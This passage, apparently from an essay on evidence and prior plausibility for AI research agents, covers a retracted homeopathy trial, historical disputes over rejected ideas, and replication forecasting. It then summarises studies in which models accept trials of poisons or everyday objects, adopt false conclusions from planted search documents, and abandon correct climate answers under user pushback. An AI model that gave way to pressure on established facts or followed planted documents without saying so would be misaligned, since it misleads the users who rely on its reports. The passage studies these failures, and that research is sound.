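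The paper was retracted in November 2025. The retraction notice mentions the agency's request and the earlier corrections, and says that the journal "no longer has confidence in the results and conclusions". It doesn't say that anyone manipulated data. *Finally the long awaited retraction notice of the infamous study by Frass* (Ernst, 2025) reproduces the full text. Nine of the 16 authors disagree with the retraction, one agrees, and six have not commented. *Trials and tribulations of responsible people trying to uphold scientific standards* (Ernst, 2026) adds that five co-authors had formally asked to withdraw their names.

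In *Statement of Disagreement by the First Author*, Frass (2025) maintains that the data are valid and that there is no evidence of misconduct. He says that trial funds paid for the remedies, that an independent pharmacy supplied them, and that any doctor trained in homeopathy could repeat the study from the published details. The vague wording of the journal's notice allows him to say this. An agent that reads only the notice will learn that the editors lost confidence, but will need the agency's report to learn why.

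An agent could also find the result again without learning that the paper was retracted. Ernst and his co-authors count more than 60 citations of the paper, and the review *Homeopathy effects in patients during oncological treatment* repeats its survival figures. An agent that treated the review as a second source would count the same 98 randomised patients twice.

None of this shows that homeopathy can't prolong the lives of people with lung cancer. If the data are worthless, the trial's likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who started with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should return to that probability, not a lower one.

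## How far can a judgment of implausibility be trusted?

The case against the homeopathy trials depends on a low prior, so it matters how often people who call a claim implausible turn out to be wrong. Quackometer quotes the homeopathic physician Peter Fisher as saying that history is "littered with examples" of implausible ideas that scientists now accept, and he named Copernicus and quantum physics. The disputes over stomach ulcers, continental drift and childbed fever are better examples, because the people who wrongly rejected those ideas were applying ordinary scientific knowledge to ordinary evidence.

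### Ulcers, continents and childbed fever

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on acid, stress or both, but the major cause turned out to be a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. Weintraub (2010), in *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*, tells the popular version, in which a medical elite thought it knew the cause and "didn't want to hear otherwise". Many accounts add that a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, had settled the question in 1954 by examining 1,180 people and finding no bacteria in their stomachs. But his staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria such as *H. pylori*.

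Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory, for decent reasons. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and other teams could not reproduce their findings. Surgeons were also getting good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. A low prior for bacteria was therefore reasonable in 1950, even though it was wrong.

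In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported on 100 patients in Perth, Australia. All 13 with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium now called Helicobacter pylori, but it might have caused the ulcers or merely settled in damaged tissue. Marshall drank a culture of it and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer. In 1988 Marshall and colleagues published a double-blind trial in which ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacterium and 21% of those who had got rid of it. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics.

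Acceptance took about ten years from the first full report and six years from the trial. Not everyone rejected the idea at first. According to *Delayed Gratification*, many gastroenterologists scoffed when Marshall presented it at a workshop in Brussels, but microbiologists there started looking for the bacterium themselves. Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan (2013), in *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders*, recall that the discovery "generated excitement".

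Continental drift took much longer to be accepted. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass. Their coastlines fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Wegener suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides had pushed the continents apart, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also relied on faulty measurements that put Greenland's movement at more than ten metres a year. The true figure is about two centimetres.

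Most American geologists rejected the theory, but it always had serious supporters elsewhere. Alexander du Toit in South Africa collected more geological matches, and around 1930 Arthur Holmes in Britain suggested that slow currents of hot rock could carry the continents. Evidence from the sea floor later persuaded nearly everyone. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews explained the magnetic stripes there as rock that had formed at a mid-ocean ridge, recorded the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time, and then moved outwards. Surveys soon found matching stripes on both sides of a ridge. By about 1970 most geologists accepted that the continents move, although they still disagreed about what moves them.

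The dismissal of Ignaz Semmelweis is harder to excuse. In 1846, 11.4% of mothers died in the maternity clinic where Vienna's medical students trained, compared with 2.8% in the same hospital's clinic where midwives trained. The students often came to deliveries straight from autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that they carried decaying matter on their hands, and in May 1847 he made them wash in chlorinated lime. In 1848 about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic. Luck cannot explain a drop of that size, and a general decline in the disease can't explain most of it, because the midwives' clinic improved much less.

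Semmelweis had prominent supporters in Vienna, two of whom publicised his results, and many British doctors already believed that birth attendants could spread childbed fever. But he published no full account until 1861, and he overstated his claim by blaming decaying matter for every case of the disease. The Copenhagen obstetrician Carl Levy thought it improbable that enough decaying matter could lodge under a student's fingernails to kill a patient. Hospitals widely adopted disinfection only in the 1870s and 1880s, after Louis Pasteur and Joseph Lister had made germs a familiar explanation. Levy and other critics already had strong evidence in the death rates, and they could have tested the claim at almost no expense by washing their hands.

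### The ideas that stayed rejected

These stories suggest that experts often reject true ideas at first, but an agent needs to know how often a rejected idea is true.

Suppose scientists hear 1,000 startling claims, of which ten are true. They reject 99% of the false claims, or about 980, but also six of the ten true ones. Historians could later document six cases in which outsiders were right all along, but a rejected claim would still have only about a 0.6% chance of being true.

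Few people write books about the 980 failed ideas. On Science-Based Medicine, Steven Novella lists some that are still remembered, including phrenology, radioactive tonics, and N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that many French physicists reported seeing in the early 1900s. Nobody has a complete count of failed ideas. The list of vindicated ideas is also incomplete, since it leaves out true ideas that nobody has revived yet.

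The Quackometer post challenges readers to find a good example of a truly implausible hypothesis that scientists later confirmed. It classes quantum physics and the moving Earth as merely *counterintuitive* because they conflicted with everyday experience or received authority, whereas homeopathy conflicts with well-established science. That distinction is useful, but it is too easy to apply in hindsight. If anyone can relabel a vindicated idea as counterintuitive, no implausible idea will ever count as having been right. Many geologists in the 1920s would have said that continental drift conflicted with established science, and they could have cited Jeffreys's calculation.

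### A convincing mechanism that raised deaths

Plausibility can also make a prior too high. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors expected them to save lives, and many were already prescribing them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

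Doctors were right that extra heartbeats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could save lives only if the extra beats were causing the deaths and the drugs did no greater harm. A doctor who is 80% sure of each of these four steps should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion, if the steps are independent. In industry surveys, only about one in ten drugs entering human trials gains approval, though nearly all have a proposed mechanism.

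The history of ulcers includes the same mistake. Germ theory made it plausible that infected teeth and tonsils could spread disease around the body. Radomski and colleagues describe how the researcher Edward Rosenow advised surgeons to treat ulcers by removing these teeth and tonsils. Critics later pointed out that removing every possible source of infection was impossible and life-threatening, and that people with such infections could remain healthy.

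### How well people predict replications

Historical cases cannot show how often judgments of plausibility are right, because people choose the cases for their outcomes. A fair test needs forecasts recorded in advance. The largest collections of such forecasts are about whether published findings will replicate, which usually means that a new study gets a significant result in the same direction. These forecasts are posteriors, because the forecasters know that the original result was positive, but they still show how well people combine plausibility with evidence.

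Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Some read only a short description of each study, so they had to rely mainly on how plausible it sounded. Others also learned how strong the original evidence was.

Experts have mostly made their forecasts in surveys and prediction markets. In a market, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.7 implies roughly a 70% chance of replication. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four forecasting projects. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026), Mody and colleagues tested a newer market and repliCATS, a project in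 which small groups discuss each paper before forecasting.

| Forecasters | Findings checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, description only | 27 | 58% |
| Lay people told the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |
| Researchers' surveys, four projects | 103 | 66% |
| Prediction markets, four projects | 103 | 73% |
| Replication Markets | 37 | 73% |
| repliCATS groups | 37 | 68% |

About half of the 103 findings replicated, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The rows don't allow a fair comparison between lay people and experts, because the findings differ and the lay figures score individuals, while the others score groups. But the first two rows suggest that lay people could predict replication slightly better than chance from plausibility alone, and better still when they saw the evidence.

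Lay people predicted replication more accurately when they agreed with each other. Nine of the ten findings they were most confident in replicated, and none of the four they doubted most did. They were divided on the 13 in between, five of which replicated. This pattern fits Novella's argument in *In Defense of Prior Probability* (2015) that judgments of plausibility are clear at the extremes and less clear towards the middle. But with only four strongly doubted findings, the true replication rate for such findings could still be as high as about 50%.

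Experts tended to be too optimistic. The average market price across the 103 findings was 63%, but only 49% replicated. In the psychology project, traders expected 56% to replicate, and 38% did. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues used prices from that project to estimate how probable the hypotheses had been before anyone tested them. The median was 9%, and the real figure was probably lower if the traders were too optimistic. The statistician Andrew Gelman disliked their description of such hypotheses as simply true or false.

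A formula that includes no judgment of plausibility can predict replications more accurately than these markets. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how large the true effects in a field tend to be, then predicted each replication from the original p-value alone. Their forecasts had a lower average squared error than the market prices, even though traders also knew the p-values and could read the papers. Whatever traders learned from reading did not make up for their optimism. In experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate that a finding with p = 0.05 has only a 25% chance of replicating in a study of the same size, and one with p = 0.01 has a 40% chance.

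Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to make judgments of implausibility reliable. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but specialists in the field were no better than other academics, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An agent should therefore be careful about adopting a prior just because a specialist stated it firmly.

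People in these studies erred mainly by believing too much. This is weak evidence about how well people judge claims like homeopathy or telepathy, because most of the findings they judged came from respectable journals and few contradicted basic scientific principles. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) also found that markets predicted outcomes to some extent but were "far from perfect", and that running the replication was much more informative.

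### How well language models predict results

Automated forecasts of replication have improved but are still erratic. The Center for Open Science ran a three-round competition and graded entries with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and eight of 15 did in the third. In the last two rounds, about 30% of the claims in the lowest fifth of forecasts still replicated. A low forecast from one of these systems is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't justify a prior anywhere near as low as 1 in 100.

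Language models can also predict results they have not seen, although this is hard to test because a model may have read the answer in training. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and it did as well as human forecasters or better. To check for memorised answers, they looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, and accuracy was no worse. The correlation shows that the model can rank effects, but not that it predicts their sizes correctly, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged.

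Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, also tested how accurately models predict the size of effects. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and had the models forecast 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast the 862 effects from papers released since May 2026, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and a mean squared error of 0.021. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a mean squared error of 0.035, and always predicting zero gave 0.040.

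Vivalt took several precautions against memorised answers. Each model forecast results only for papers that came out after its reported knowledge cut-off, without web access or other tools. Vivalt also searched talks, abstracts and the press for earlier disclosures and removed papers whose results had leaked. The models had to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers in the study but recognised some from excluded papers, so the check evidently worked at least some of the time. Finally, the models' advantage remained even after the best-forecast papers, about half of the total, were removed, which suggests that a few leaked papers don't explain the accuracy.

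The models also gave ranges that were meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they contained it only 65% of the time.

Predictions in the natural sciences look much worse. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy was about 20% however confident they were. Background knowledge selected by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but background that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

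All of these questions came from papers published after March 2025. GPT-5.2, one of the models tested, may have seen some of those papers in training, since OpenAI gives its cut-off as August 2025. But memorisation would have raised the scores, so it can't explain why they were low. Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may do better. The kind of question probably matters too, because economic effects are mostly small and similar to one another, while a chemistry question may have a precise answer that depends on one unusual detail. An agent's record in economics is therefore weak evidence of whether to trust its priors in chemistry.

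None of this research tests very low probabilities. Vivalt's ranges test only whether results fall outside them one time in five, as they should, and a model could pass that test and still be very bad at telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Even if a model gave 1,459 separate claims a probability of 1 in 10,000 and all of them proved false, that would show only that its true error rate was probably below about 1 in 500. A prior of 1 in 10,000 has to be justified by the reasons for it, because nobody has a long enough record of forecasts to test it.

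### Which reasons justify a very low prior

The best reason to judge a result implausible is that it conflicts with well-tested physics or chemistry. Novella argues that the evidence needed to overturn a conclusion should be proportional to the evidence that established it, and some laws have survived an enormous number of tests. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in a billion attempts. Most physicists still expected a mistake, because a century of experiments supported the rule that nothing travels faster than light. The team asked others to help look for a mistake, and in 2012 it traced most of the discrepancy to a loose fibre-optic connection.

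Physicists can also misapply a good law. A commenter on the Quackometer post mentions Lord Kelvin, who calculated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was far too young for Darwin's theory of evolution. Kelvin's thermodynamics was sound, but he assumed that heat inside the Earth moved only by conduction and that nothing was producing more of it. Similarly, Jeffreys's calculation showed that the forces Wegener proposed could not move the continents, but it did not rule out other mechanisms.

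An agent should therefore ask whether a law rules out the claim or only one explanation of it. The chemical objection to homeopathy applies to almost every explanation of how a remedy could work if none of the original substance is left in it, but not if some remains.

The chance of misreading a paper limits how low a prior can go. Suppose an agent decides that a remedy contradicts chemistry and gives it a prior of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the agent has misread the paper and the pills contain a real dose of a drug, in which case the remedy would have a 10% chance of working. Together, these possibilities give a prior of about 1 in 900. Almost all of that comes from the chance of a misreading, so checking the dilution would do more to justify a prior of 1 in 10,000 than reading more about chemistry.

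The lack of a known mechanism deserves much less weight than a conflict with established science. Doctors used aspirin for over 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and geologists accepted continental drift while still arguing about its cause. When an agent knows of no mechanism and no conflict with established science, it should use the base rate for similar claims. For a new drug, that might be 10%, or somewhat less if the drugs behind that figure had better-understood mechanisms, but it would not be as low as 1 in 10,000.

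Unfamiliarity by itself deserves almost no weight. The microbiologists and gastroenterologists in Brussels heard the same findings about ulcers, and the microbiologists were probably more willing to investigate because new bacteria were ordinary in their field. If an agent finds a claim strange, it should try to name the established fact that the claim contradicts. If it can't, the claim may only seem strange because it was rare in the agent's training text.

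Never having heard of something can still be evidence against it if the agent would have expected to hear of it. Suppose someone says that a cheap pill has been curing diabetes since 1990. If that were true, there would be at least a 99% chance that the agent had encountered it in training, so the fact that it hasn't heard of the pill makes the claim about 100 times less probable.

That argument fails for events after the model's training ended. The model would have no information about such an event whether or not it had happened, so the lack of information has a likelihood ratio of 1. Models still sometimes reject genuine news for this reason. According to Vivalt, GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff is September 2024, more than a year before *The Oncologist* retracted the lung cancer trial. If an agent running on that model finds the retraction notice, the model's lack of information about a retraction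 is no reason to doubt the notice. The relevant prior is the probability that a notice on a journal's own website isn't genuine, which is very low.

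## Do research agents accept implausible evidence too readily?

A low prior protects an agent from accepting a false result only if the agent still relies on that prior after reading the evidence. Mo and colleagues tested this with MedCounterFact, a set of medical questions whose trial reports describe meaningless, absurd or poisonous treatments.

### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

Mo and colleagues started with 203 questions that Cochrane reviewers had already answered from randomised trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same when a treatment was compared with an alternative, and comes with the relevant trial reports, about two on average. The team made four versions of each question by replacing the treatment's name wherever it appeared with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real treatment that usually had nothing to do with the condition,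 an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. They left everything else unchanged, including the results. Three of the toxic versions failed, which left 809 items.

Nine language models answered the questions with and without the trial reports. They either chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain" or answered in their own words. Without the reports, the models answered "uncertain" fairly often for the substitutes, so they seem to have recognised some of them as implausible. With the reports, they answered "uncertain" much less often and gave largely the same answers as for the real treatments.

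Asking the models to answer as an experienced clinician and Cochrane author made no difference. When the team told the models to question whether claims were plausible and to lean towards "uncertain" if they weren't, they answered "uncertain" more often. But on average, every model still chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the substitutes than for the original treatments, even though someone using background knowledge would doubt bowling balls far more than blood-pressure drugs.

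Without trial reports, the models' written reasoning about everyday objects usually contained some hint that something was odd, often in more than 80% of cases. Adding the reports cut that share sharply. For toxic substances, up to 80% of answers showed no hesitation once the model had the reports. Models rarely objected outright, although one questioned a trial because cocaine has no place in HIV treatment. More often, a model that noticed the oddity explained it away. One suggested that "SIM card" might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material.

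That guess is reasonable, because the best explanation for a reported trial of SIM cards is that somebody put the wrong word in the text, just as trickery or error was the best explanation for Gloria Stewart's card-guessing. But a model that reasons this way should tell the reader that the report seems to contain a mistake.

Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, internally represented the word "toaster". The model represented it as an object at the first mention, but consistently as a treatment after about six mentions in the altered trial reports. Scattering the word through unrelated sentences from trial reports did not have this effect. The result covers only one word in one model, but it fits the pattern in the answers.

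Two attempted fixes had little effect. In one, a second model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge, then received that answer alongside the trial reports. Both fixes made the two small models tested slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the evidence, even after an explicit warning that it violated common sense.

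Some answers that followed the reports were not mistakes. "Blirbex" could be a new drug, and a model that has never heard of it should start from the base rate for new drugs and update on the trial. The correct answer to 46% of the original questions was "no difference", which a sceptic might also say of a bowling ball compared with a placebo. The failures are clearest when a model credited an object or a poison with a benefit.

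The models are also old, and five of the nine had only seven or eight billion parameters. The two commercial ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, were cheaper versions from 2025. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, however, so size alone may not solve the problem. Extra training in reasoning or on medical text didn't help either.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) provide some indirect evidence about a newer model, GPT-5.4. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, they added a fabricated clinical claim supporting a wrong option to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time, compared with 63% for a much smaller DeepSeek model. That is an improvement, but the wrong options in a medical exam are conceivable, so the result doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would treat a trial of mustard gas.

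### When following the text is the right answer

Arguably, the models did what the questions asked. The questions begin "Given these studies", and a person can accurately report what a study found without believing it. Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally be faithful to the text they receive, and don't say how a model should respond in every such case. A model that overrode every surprising document would miss real discoveries, as did the agents that kept their original answers after researchers reversed the data.

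This defence works when the user wants to know what the documents say. Someone reviewing homeopathy trials needs the numbers the trials reported, and a model that replaced them with its own expectations would ruin the review. But people usually ask a research agent whether a treatment works, and the defence fails for that question. It also fails for the sceptical prompt, because the team had told the models to consider plausibility and given them a suitable answer to choose.

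An agent can usually be faithful to the reports without misleading anyone. It could write, "The reports describe longer survival with mustard gas, but mustard gas is a poison, so they almost certainly contain an error." The multiple-choice format left little room for such an answer, but the models had the same problem when they could write freely.

### False documents in the search results

An agent that can search may find out that a document is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave 100 research tasks to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent with three language models. They prepared a false conclusion for each task, along with a total of 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions, and placed some of the documents among the agents' search results. They then counted the final reports that endorsed the false conclusion, excluding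 those that only mentioned or rebutted it.

None of the reports reached the false conclusion without a false document, but 54.7% did with one, 61.0% with three, and 58.3% with five. If the agents gave the extra documents little weight because documents making the same claim may not be independent, they should also have been more careful with the first.

Agents were more likely to accept a claim from a source that looked respectable. When three documents were styled as academic papers from prestigious-sounding institutions, 61.0% of reports adopted the false conclusion. The figure was 46.2% if the institutions sounded obscure, and 37.5% if the documents were social media posts from prestigious-sounding institutions. Some preference for papers is reasonable, because reviewers have usually checked them. But anyone with a language model can now produce something that looks like a paper, so looking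 like one is weak evidence.

Timing mattered more than anything else about the documents. The false conclusion appeared in 40.5% of reports when the agent saw the documents before starting its research, 44.2% when it saw them during the research, and 85.5% when it saw them just before writing. Later searches can contradict a false document or push it out of the agent's notes. An agent about to write does no more searches, and the 85.5% rate suggests that it rarely rejects a false document by judging the document itself.

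Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial system, Gemini Deep Research, by supplying the documents as local files while leaving its web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The rate was 8% when the three documents came from obscure-sounding institutions. People who supply files often want the system to rely on them, so these rates may be higher than they would be for documents the system found itself.

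The models that ran the open-source agents could identify a document as misleading when asked to check it, yet still rely on it when writing a report. Zhu and colleagues had kept only documents that five language models with access to search all judged misleading, and those five included the three that ran the open-source agents. This does not show that models are good at spotting false documents in general, because the team had excluded any that a checker failed to catch.

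The team tested two defences on DeerFlow. Without them, it adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of reports, depending on the language model. An instruction to treat everything as unverified until another reliable source confirmed it lowered the range to 37% to 57%. Adding a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20% to 58%. With both defences, the range was 15% to 62%, and the weakest of the three models did slightly worse than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

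Most of this is weak evidence about how agents use priors. In a pilot, for example, one false claim was that China's trust industry would become the fastest-growing part of its financial sector, which even someone with good general knowledge could not dismiss without looking it up. The agents' main mistake was failing to check a believable claim, whereas the models in MedCounterFact had enough background knowledge to be suspicious immediately.

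### A false summary against the records

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests whether agents check a convenient answer against the underlying records. One of its 100 questions asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can find the answer by combining a supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery logs. A second set of records leads to the same answer, but no single record states it. The agent then faces the same question with one added document, a short trade review that names the wrong supplier.

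The table gives averages over three runs for the four models that did well without the false document.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

A different agent program, MiroFlow, also running GPT-5.4, fell from 70% to 22%. So the problem is not peculiar to one agent's design.

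Giving the trade review some weight was reasonable. An agent has no prior reason to favour one supplier over another, and trade publications probably get most such facts right. But the agents tended to stop at the review, even though they could have checked it. With the false document in the collection, GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. It didn't always need a complete set, since it got 81 of the 100 questions right without the false document.

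GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly when it was given all the records directly, without any searching. Adding the false document reduced its score to 91 out of 100, so the model could usually resolve the contradiction once it had the records. Searching longer would not have fixed every case, though. The researchers examined three failures closely, and in two of them the agent gave the false answer after it had already retrieved evidence against it.

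A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two other instructions, which specifically told it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records, raised the score to 67 and 64. Both scores are probably higher than the model would get in practice, because the people who wrote the instructions knew what kind of document would mislead it.

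The source of the false answer mattered only when that source was the least credible one. GPT-5.4 got 35 questions right when the false answer came from a hedged, anonymous forum post, and 12 when it came from either the trade review or an official audit report.

The agent had access to both the records and the review, and an answer faithful to all of them would have been correct. So faithfulness to the supplied text does not excuse the agent's error here either.

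### When the only evidence is someone's word

A user who says "I don't think that's right" offers almost no data, whereas a document can offer some. If users object to 60% of a model's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, an objection is three times as likely when the answer is wrong. A model that was 95% sure of its answer should then become 86% sure, and one that was 99.9% sure should become 99.7% sure. Further objections from the same user should count for even less, because they mostly repeat the same belief.

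Models moved much further than this in a UNESCO and University College London study of climate questions, published in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly. The researchers then challenged 15 models on questions the models had answered correctly, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by offering fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some ended up agreeing that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

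Of the answers that changed, roughly eight in ten did so at the first disagreement. If the same share applies to the fall in accuracy, plain disagreement accounts for about 25 to 28 of the points lost, which is hard to justify for established facts. The challenges escalated in a fixed order, so the answers that were easiest to overturn had already changed before anyone offered evidence. The result therefore doesn't show that disagreement is more persuasive than evidence.

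Ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain this. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. The models were weaker at judging whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a claim, which is closer to what a research agent does. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time on this task.

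Other tests have found that models give in much less often. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions and challenged each correct answer once. The models accepted a bare false claim 8.7% of the time, but 5.7% of the time when the user appealed to an expert consensus and cited fabricated guidelines. When the false claim was in the user's first message instead, fabricated guidelines raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1%. The difference may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the evidence when the challenge came after they had answered.

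The models also gave in to supposed physicians more often than to laypeople (9.0% versus 5.1% when the model's answer had been correct). A small difference in that direction is reasonable, because a doctor who objects to a medical answer is more likely to be right.

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested models on the same questions with either a fabricated clinical claim or a sentence that merely asserted that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion, compared with 21% after the fabricated claim. The assertion also swayed the two other models more. The content justifies the opposite pattern, since the clinical claim would be relevant if it were true, while the assertion gives no reason to believe it.

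One of those models, gpt-oss-120b, adopted the asserted answer 62% of the time. The same model accepted fewer than 1% of the false claims in the test by Ping and colleagues. Differences between the questions may explain much of this gap. A model is less confident in its answers to difficult exam questions, so it has more reason to defer, and a sentence after the options that identifies one as correct looks like an answer key. The acceptance rate therefore means little unless we also know how confident the model was beforehand.

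The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, 53 when it had no stated source, and only 4 when it was attributed to a patient. Trusting an authority more than a patient is sensible for most medical questions, but it is less clear why an unattributed assertion should have nearly as much influence as one from an authority.

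Someone who reads only the final answer often cannot tell that an unsupported sentence decided it. In a subset of 1,153 questions where the added sentence had no stated source, 87% of GPT-5.4's answers did not mention the sentence, and 61% of those had adopted the wrong option. With fabricated evidence, 52% of the answers did not mention it, but only 2% of those had adopted the wrong option.

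## Do research agents dismiss evidence they should follow?

The models in MedCounterFact accepted trials of bowling balls, even though their background knowledge should have made them question the trials. Zhang and Li looked for the opposite error. They gave research agents biological data that pointed to a well-known answer, altered the data to point to a different one, and checked whether the agents' answers changed.

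### Deleting and reversing the evidence

The main experiment uses 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published studies of gene activity in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a standard marker. In the study's data, PECAM1 also distinguishes endothelial cells from other cells better than the other three genes do.

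Zhang and Li made three altered copies of each dataset. In the first, they only shuffled and renamed items, which should not affect the answer. In the second, they removed the evidence, here by deleting PECAM1. In the third, they reversed it by swapping the values for PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so that the data supported PAX7. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm which answer, if any, each copy supported. Each run started fresh with one copy and no web access. In separate runs, they gave the agents the question without any data.

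On the hamstring question, the agent chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs with the original data. It also chose PECAM1 in all 16 runs after the gene was deleted from the data, and said in only three that the data could not settle the question. One agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and picked it anyway as "the only option left". After the swap, the agent switched to PAX7 in five runs and kept PECAM1 in 11.

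To score this, Zhang and Li define *evidence-grounded accuracy*. A run counts only if the agent meets three conditions:

- with the original data, it gives the right answer;
- with the evidence withdrawn, it changes its answer or says that the data do not support one;
- with the evidence reversed, it gives the answer that the data now support.

On the hamstring question, ordinary accuracy was 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy was 19% (3 out of 16). The table shows results for all 18 questions, with three runs per model on each copy.

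| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Random variation doesn't explain the gap, because shuffling the data changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

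Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer once the evidence was gone but didn't mention that anything was missing. If the second condition requires models to say explicitly that the data are inadequate, they all score between 17% and 28%.

### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

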